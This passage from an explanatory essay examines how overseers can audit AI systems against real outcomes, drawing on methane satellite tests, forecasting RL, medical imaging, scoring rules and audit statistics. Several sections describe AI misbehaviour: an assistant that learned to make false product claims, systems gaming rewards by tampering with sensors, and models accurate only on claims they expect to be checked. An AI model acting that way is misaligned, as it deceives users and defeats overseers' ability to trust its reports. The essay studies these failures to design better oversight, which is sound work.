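| Team reported none | 41 | 34 |

These counts cover 121 of the 134 estimates, and the study's abstract does not explain the other 13. Sensitivity was 53% (46 of 87) and specificity was 100%. Eight of the nine satellite systems passed over during a release, and at least one team detected methane with each of those eight. Estimating the amount was harder, and only 55% of the estimates were within 50% of the true rate.

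The design is valuable because it revealed the 41 misses, which an ordinary field campaign at sites flagged by satellite would not have found.

But the sensitivity depends on how large the testers made the releases. These ranged from 0.03 to 1.6 tonnes an hour, while Landsat and Sentinel-2, which cover most of the world's land, have estimated detection limits of about 1 to 5 tonnes an hour. Many of the misses were therefore unsurprising. *Single-blind validation of space-based point-source detection and quantification of onshore methane emissions* describes an earlier test with releases of up to 7.2 tonnes an hour, in which teams identified 71% of the emissions. An overseer should ask for the sensitivity at each release size, because a developer can raise the overall figure by asking for larger releases.

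The absence of false alarms is encouraging but not conclusive. A system with a false alarm rate of 8% would have about a one in twenty chance of raising none on 34 blanks, and at that rate most alerts would be false wherever leaks are rare. The 34 results were also not all independent, because several teams sometimes analysed the same pass.

Knowing where to look also helped the teams. Sherwin and colleagues examined the full images the teams submitted and warn that, without a known location, some real plumes might have been hard to tell from background patterns. The site was bare desert with little equipment, whereas a gas plant has buildings, pipes and machinery that can confuse the analysis. Most teams submitted results for only some of the satellites they could have used. The test shows what these systems can detect in good conditions, but finding an unexpected leak at a crowded site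 is harder.

A more demanding staged test would hide releases among ordinary industrial sites and have the teams search for them. A real leak nearby could then make a correct detection look like a false alarm, but the testers could use aircraft to check for other leaks, as the Stanford team did.

### Alerts that few operators answer

When satellites search for real leaks, the overseer no longer knows the answer in advance and has to rely on people at the site. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System, which combines data from more than 30 satellite instruments and notifies governments and companies of large leaks. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that AI-assisted workflows found 80% to 85% of the confirmed detections before expert review and let analysts process 12 to 15 times as much data.

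"Confirmed" here means that UNEP's analysts accepted the detection. They review every AI flag before sending an alert, which probably prevents many false alarms. But the 80% to 85% figure excludes leaks that neither the AI nor the analysts noticed, so it is weak evidence of what share of all leaks the system finds. Because of this review, as at Nazca, no operator would check a real plume that only the AI could recognise.

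An alert can be checked against the outcome only if the operator then investigates it. UNEP (2026) reported in June that the system had issued more than 5,000 alerts in 33 countries, and that only 13% of alerts receive a response, meaning someone investigates and sends information back. In EAGLE, by comparison, half of the flagged patients had the recommended ultrasound.

Bonasia (2025), in *Fossils’ response to methane leaks improves too slowly*, reports that the share rose from 1% to 12% over the previous year, so the increase to 13% by June 2026 suggests that progress had slowed. *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (Global Issues, 2026) repeated the 13% figure in July. UNEP wants to help countries reach 80% by 2030. *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (Business News This Week, 2026), a statement dated 12 November, reports that 13 countries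 have reached 80%, up from 10 in June, but gives no new worldwide share.

Some alerts have been clearly confirmed. UNEP describes a leak in Algeria that lasted for decades until an alert prompted its repair. By November the system had contributed to action on 46 major sources in 13 countries. These cases show that the alerts can be right and useful, but they can't be used to calculate a positive predictive value. A response also doesn't confirm a leak, since an operator who investigates and reports finding nothing has still responded.

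Operators who answer alerts may also differ from those who ignore them. A company with a good maintenance crew is more likely to investigate and may have fewer leaks. The person checking may be responsible for the leak, and so have a reason to report that there was none. Even an honest operator can arrive after a temporary release has ended and find nothing. A later satellite pass can show whether the plume is still there, but its absence could mean that someone repaired the leak, that it stopped by itself or that the first detection was mistaken.

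UNEP could learn more about the system's accuracy by sending aircraft to a random sample of sites. The sample would need to include sites with no alert and sites where analysts had rejected a flag. The aircraft would have to fly soon after the satellite passes, because a leak can start or stop within hours. The aircraft used in Arizona were sensitive enough to serve as a reference standard for satellites, and UNEP would not have to wait for operators or get their permission to inspect the equipment from the air.

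## Outcomes as a training signal and as an audit of AI systems

Operators' replies to methane alerts help UNEP judge a detection system that already exists. A developer can also use outcomes to build a system, by rewarding a model when its claims prove true. The Mayo researchers trained their heart network on outcomes in a similar way, but only for one question. A general AI system makes claims on almost any subject, and nobody will ever record an outcome for many of them. Its overseer could train and audit it on the claims that have recorded outcomes, but would still have to decide how far to trust it on the others.

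### Rewarding a model for what came true

Suppose a model gives a probability *p* that something will happen, and *y* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Developers usually choose one of two rewards:

Brier reward = −(*p* − *y*)²

log reward = *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

If a model states probability *p* and the true chance is *q*, the average Brier reward is −(*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*), which is highest when *p* equals *q*. The average log reward is also highest there. Statisticians call such rewards proper scoring rules because a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its own estimate of the probability.

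The log rule penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier rule. If a model gives a 1% chance to something that then happens, its Brier reward is −0.98 and its log reward is −4.6. At 0.1%, the Brier reward barely changes, but the log reward falls to −6.9. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that rules with the same best answer can therefore give different training signals when examples are limited.

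Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward, often by having it answer the same question several times and comparing the answers. Suppose four attempts give 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The Brier rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.30. Training then makes the reasoning behind the two higher-scoring answers more likely and the reasoning behind the other two less likely. If the true chance was 30%, this outcome pushed the model in the wrong direction. The method needs many questions for such errors to average out.

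### Forecasting experiments

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small language model on 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and about 100,000 generated by software. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a larger model on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. The table gives Brier scores, the average squared error of the forecasts. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

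| Test questions | Before training | After training | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket (2025 study) | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) |
| 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus (2026 study) | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) |
| 500 generated from news (2026 study) | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 (Qwen3-235B) |

Both trained models beat another model that was much larger in the 2026 study and probably much larger in the 2025 study. But in the 2025 study, Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, well ahead of every model. The trained model's 0.190 came from combining seven answers to each question. In the 2026 study, the untrained model did hardly better than always answering 50%. Much of its improvement with training may have come from becoming less overconfident, because the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 22 to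 10 percentage points on the Metaculus questions.

Training on outcomes can also make a model overconfident. In the 2025 study, one standard method rescaled the rewards so that every question's rewards had the same spread. This weakened the rare but heavy penalties for confident mistakes, and 39.3% of the model's forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the rescaling.

The 2026 study used a second language model to determine what had happened from later news. Turtel and colleagues distinguish this from having an AI judge assess the forecast using the same information as the forecaster, which is like taking a second look at a scan instead of checking the outcome. The model that determines the outcome can misread the news, but it is never shown the forecasts, so the forecaster cannot earn a reward by influencing its decision.

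Missing outcomes are a problem here too. A question such as "Will the minister resign by December?" can be settled by June only if she has already resigned. A set of such questions settled by June would therefore include only ministers who resigned. For their 2025 test set, Turtel and colleagues avoided this by using only questions whose scheduled closing dates had passed when they collected the data.

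In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on questions that had not yet been settled, instead of old ones. Each evening the models searched the web and made forecasts on up to 500 questions due to be settled the next day. The next evening, software looked up the outcomes and updated the models. Forecasts generally improved over eight days of training. On average, the researchers discarded 35.65% of the questions because no outcome was available in time. Some events had been postponed or cancelled, so the discarded questions may have differed from the rest.

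### Medical models trained on later records

*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) applies the same kind of reward to predictions about patients. The model reads a patient's written records, estimates the probability of a later event and receives the log reward once the outcome is known. Because the input is text, this does not test perception.

Huo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *Time-to-Event Pretraining for 3D Medical Imaging*, trained a model on 18,945 chest CT scans linked to the patients' later records, with a median follow-up of five years. The model learned to predict when each of 8,192 kinds of event would first appear in a patient's record. This training raised its AUC by an average of 23.7% on eight tests of predicting future health, and did not make it worse at diagnosing current disease.

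Their method also learns from patients whose records end early. If *f*(*t*) is the predicted probability density of an event at time *t* and *S*(*t*) the predicted chance of reaching *t* without it, the training maximises:

*f*(*t*) for a patient who had the event at time *t*

*S*(*t*) for a patient whose records end at time *t* without it

When a patient leaves the hospital's records after two healthy years, the model counts her as healthy for those two years and treats her later health as unknown. This is better than discarding such patients, but it assumes that people who leave are no more likely to fall ill than similar people who stay.

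Outcomes can partly replace experts' markings on the images. *LungEvaty* (2025), which describes a model that predicts lung cancer from CT scans, reports that such markings modestly improved predictions for the first four years. A version trained without them did particularly well in years five and six, but, like the ten-year pancreas models, it may have been predicting risk that far ahead rather than detecting existing cancer.

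Much recent training in medical imaging uses a signal other than later outcomes. The survey *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes systems that write radiology reports and are rewarded when their findings match reference findings. If the reference findings come from a radiologist's report, the model loses reward for mentioning a tumour the radiologist missed, whereas a reward based on later pathology would let it learn from that tumour.

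### Asking people after the consequences

Most chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, usually given before people know whether the advice was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared these ratings with ones given after the rater saw a simulated outcome. They trained shopping assistants on each kind of rating, using language models as the raters, and then had 200 people choose products with one assistant or the other.

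| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

Customers liked both assistants about equally at first, but the one trained on immediate ratings had learned to make false claims, such as saying that a television had the resolution the customer wanted.

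The outcomes used in training were simulated, so they required no real purchases. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, as long as the assistant's own answer cannot influence it. Simulation works for a product whose features are already on file, but it would not work for a claim of superhuman perception, because a simulator could show whether a patient has a tumour only if someone already knew.

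### Supervising the process instead

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation, argued that developers should supervise how a system works instead of its results. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the James Webb Space Telescope as an example. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, and they had no earlier launches of the same telescope to rely on. A developer could likewise divide an AI system's work into steps that people understand, then judge each step separately.

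Ought gives two reasons against training AI systems only on outcomes. Outcomes are hard or impossible to collect for tasks such as forecasting over decades, so a system trained this way would be best at tasks with quick results. It may also be easier for a capable system to earn reward by making results look good, for example by interfering with the sensors that measure them, than by improving the results themselves.

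The second reason applies even to a modest medical system, because its flags can affect which outcomes people record. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an extreme example that can be described in terms of lending. Every applicant would repay a loan, but the model lends only to a group that makes up a tenth of them, then retrains on that group's repayments. The model has a single adjustable setting, so raising the predicted chance of repayment for this group lowers it for everyone else. Retraining pushes the setting as far as it will go, and the repayment records can't reveal the error because the other applicants never receive loans. A hospital that retrained a model only on the patients it had flagged could have a similar problem.

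Valdrighi and colleagues propose also training the model on people without outcomes, assuming something close to the worst about them within limits the developer can justify. In general, this bounds how far the model can be from one trained on complete outcomes, but the bound is loose when little is known about the people the model rejected.

Supervising the process is difficult because someone has to be able to follow it. A person can judge whether a literature review searched the right databases, but no cardiologist can list the steps by which a network infers a weak ventricle from an electrocardiogram. A radiologist who could follow the reasoning behind the red square in Bergen would not have needed the model. Ought concedes that in computer vision, systems trained end to end on results have replaced more structured ones, which are much worse.

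The same problem affects a newer form of the idea, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), which *thoughts on process based supervision* links to Stuhlmüller and Byun's proposal. The developer rewards each step according to whether an overseer, considering its long-term consequences, approves it in advance. The system is then not rewarded for a long plan that the overseer does not understand. But if the step is "there is a tumour here", the overseer can judge it only by the system's record.

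It seems more practical for developers to train the perceptual part on outcomes and keep the decisions around it in steps that people understand. In the Stockholm trial, a high score led to an MRI and a suspicious MRI led to a biopsy. Anyone could follow that rule, even though nobody could explain every high score. These steps limit the harm a wrong flag can do, but they don't help the women the system wrongly clears, so an overseer also needs to audit the system's negative claims.

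### How many checks without an error are enough

Suppose an overseer checks *n* claims chosen at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The overseer needs about 300 checks without an error to show that the error rate is below 1 in 100, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. The table shows what these checks would involve, using the price of an ultrasound in the EAGLE cost study and the rate of serious adverse events in PROMIS.

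| Error rate to rule out | Checks without an error | Cost as ultrasounds | Serious adverse events as template biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $540,000 | 18 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $54 million | About 1,800 |

A good system can still fail such an audit. If its true error rate is 1 in 1,000, 300 checks have about a one in four chance of including at least one error. With one error, the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the overseer would need about 470 checks to reach the same conclusion. The overseer has to fix the number of checks in advance, because one who keeps adding checks until the result looks good will approve too many bad systems.

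Developers can also get a bad system through an audit by submitting many versions. A system with an error rate of 1 in 100 gets through 300 checks without an error about 5% of the time. If a developer submits 20 such versions and their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes.

When a condition is rare, a model can also have a low error rate even if it misses every case. In the invented hospital with 30 pancreatic cancers per 100,000 scans, a model that never flagged anyone would be wrong about only 3 scans in 10,000. It would have a 91% chance of getting through 300 random checks without an error. To learn how many cancers the model misses, an overseer must apply the rule to people who have cancer. The model would have to flag every one of about 30 cancers to show a sensitivity of at least 90%, and finding 30 by random checks would take about 100,000 scans.

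Errors in the reference standard limit how low an error rate these checks can show, as they do when pathologists provide the labels. If the standard is wrong once in 100 cases, no number of checks could show that a system is wrong only once in 10,000. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) gives an example from breast cancer, where a biopsy may miss a marker that affects treatment because the needle sampled the wrong part of the tumour. The study therefore checks biopsy readings against the tissue removed at surgery.

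### Why nobody should be able to predict the checks

The rule of three applies only to claims that had a chance of being checked. Suppose an overseer checks every claim of one kind and no others, and that kind makes up a tenth of a system's claims. The system makes no errors on those claims but is wrong about 20% of the rest. After 300 checks without an error, the overseer might believe that the error rate is below 1%, when it is 18% across all claims. If the overseer had chosen 300 claims at random from the full set, about 54 would have been wrong.

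This can happen without any intent to deceive. If developers improve a system by fixing the errors that audits reveal, and the audits always cover the same kinds of claim, the system will improve mainly on those. A system that can recognise which claims people check could also learn to be accurate only on those, since errors elsewhere would never reduce its reward.

The overseer should therefore record a claim before choosing at random whether to check it, so that nothing in the claim reveals the decision. Some kinds of claim can have a higher chance of being checked, as in the forest surveys, but every kind needs some chance. This is impossible for claims that nobody can check.

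### From claims with outcomes to claims without

Many people hope that a model trained to be right where outcomes exist will also report truthfully where they don't. That hope depends on four premises:

1. The model has information about the fact itself, such as whether a tumour is present.
2. The outcomes used in training reward accurate reports of that fact.
3. Training leads the model to report what it perceives, and not to follow another rule that earns the same reward.
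4. The model continues to do so when there is no outcome to check.

A model's success on outcome checks supports the premise that it has relevant information, although that information may be more about risk than present disease, as with the heart network and REDMOD. The premise about what training leads the model to do is harder to test. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, with a story about an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. A thief might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still shows it. The system could know that the diamond is gone while people watching the picture think it is safe.

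A developer could train the system to answer questions about the diamond, using cases where people know the answer. A system would do well in this training whether it reported its own information about the diamond or predicted what a person watching the picture would believe. The two methods would give different answers only in cases that had fooled people, and those cases would be missing from the training or wrongly labelled.

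An outcome check removes part of this problem, because an inspector can open the vault and look. Training on the inspector's findings would penalise a system that merely described what people believed from the picture, but not one that predicted what the inspector would write in the logbook.

### Learning to predict the record

In medicine, recorded outcomes can differ systematically from the truth. For example, *Breast cancer risk assessment for screening* counts women as healthy if they had no diagnosed disease for at least two years, which could include some women with slow-growing tumours.

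Suppose a model detects such a tumour with 99% confidence. Tumours like this have a 20% chance of being diagnosed within two years. The developer asks "Is there a tumour?" but bases the reward on the two-year record.

| Answer | Average Brier reward |
|---|---|
| 99%, what the model perceives | −0.78 |
| 20%, what the record will probably show | −0.16 |

Training would push the model towards answering 20%. The scoring rule is still proper, but it rewards an honest forecast of the recorded diagnosis rather than of whether the patient has a tumour. More data would only make the model better at predicting the record.

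Some of the events in Huo and colleagues' study are even further from the image, such as a prescription for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A model can predict the prescription partly by learning which patients doctors choose to treat. That prediction may be useful to a hospital, but it could mislead someone who wanted to know whether the scan showed a clot.

Developers can make the question match the record by asking, "Will doctors diagnose a tumour within two years?" Training then rewards the right answer to that question, but it doesn't teach the model to report what it perceives now. A better test would use two reference standards with different weaknesses. A developer could train a prostate model on ordinary hospital records and test it on men who all had a template biopsy, as in PROMIS. A model that had learned to predict hospital records would tend to miss the tumours that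 hospitals miss, while one that reported what it perceived would flag at least some of them. Staged tests, such as the methane releases in Arizona, can provide the second standard where people can safely create the thing to be detected.

### Evidence that accuracy carries over

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the uncorrected answers of a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. When the training also gave weight to GPT-4's own confident answers, GPT-4 often came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The imperfect answers were apparently enough to draw out abilities GPT-4 already had. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

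This is encouraging for training on outcomes, because medical records also contain errors. But Burns and colleagues warned that future models may be better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's errors. Errors in medical records also follow patterns, such as missing slow-growing tumours, which makes them easier to learn than random mistakes.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues, 2023) tested transfer more directly. The researchers trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple statistical readouts of the models' internal activity, fitted on questions without Bob, could often still recover the right answer when Bob appeared. The best method recovered 89% of the lost performance, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit it. However, the models' errors were artificial,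 and the researchers knew all the answers.

Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants also provide some evidence. Training on hindsight ratings about products also raised a model's average score on a set of tests for false statements from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it slightly, to 0.43. The gain is modest, but the training did not include those tests.

All of these experiments measured transfer to questions with known answers, because only those could be scored. An overseer can make the test harder by leaving one kind of claim out of training, waiting for its outcomes and then checking whether the model was right. Success on several such tests would justify more trust. The overseer would still be assuming, though, that the model's accuracy extends to claims nobody can ever check, such as whether a removed tumour would have killed the patient.

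### Outcomes that arrive after the model has gone

Even when outcomes exist, they may come too late to help with the model that made the claims. In May 2025, Turtel and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 as their example of a frontier model, and eleven months later Han and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as their strong comparison. The table is based on the assumption that a developer replaces a general model once a year, but replacements may be more frequent.

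| Outcome | Wait | Newer versions by then |
|---|---|---|
| Next-day question in FutureWorld | 1 day | 0 |
| Diagnosis of a weak heart in EAGLE | Up to 90 days | 0 |
| Interval cancer | Up to 2 years | 2 |
| Future cancer in a UK study of negative mammograms | Up to 5 years | 5 |
| No cancer after a high AI score, in Martiniussen and colleagues' study | Up to 6 years | 6 |

The UK study, *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, tested four algorithms on 112,621 mammograms from 2014 to 2017. Medical software changes more slowly than general-purpose models, but the system tested in the MASAI trial already had a successor when the results came out.

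Slow outcomes are hard to fit into training, so a developer who trains on whatever arrives in time will mostly reward claims about the near future. Han and colleagues discarded every question that had no outcome at the first attempt, even if one appeared a day later, and they describe longer delays as an open problem.

An overseer can use what is known about an old version of a system to check a new one. If the old version's error rate is known to be below 1%, the overseer can run both versions on the same claims and check a random sample of those on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 2% of claims, and the new version is right in all 50 disagreements checked. By the rule of three, it is wrong in at most 6% of disagreements, which adds at most 0.12 percentage points to the error rate. The new version's error rate is then below about 1.1%, with at least 90% confidence because the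 result combines two uncertain limits. This method works only if the versions seldom disagree and the kinds of cases have not changed.

Stored outcomes let researchers test new software on old mammograms, but they are less useful for testing general models. Turtel and colleagues' 2026 test used events from February 2025 onwards, after their model's training text ended. A newer model may have been trained on reports of those events, so a good score could come from memorization. Hospitals can keep patients' outcomes private and reuse the same scans to test many versions, but news events are public, so an overseer of a general model needs a steady supply of new questions and has to wait for the answers.
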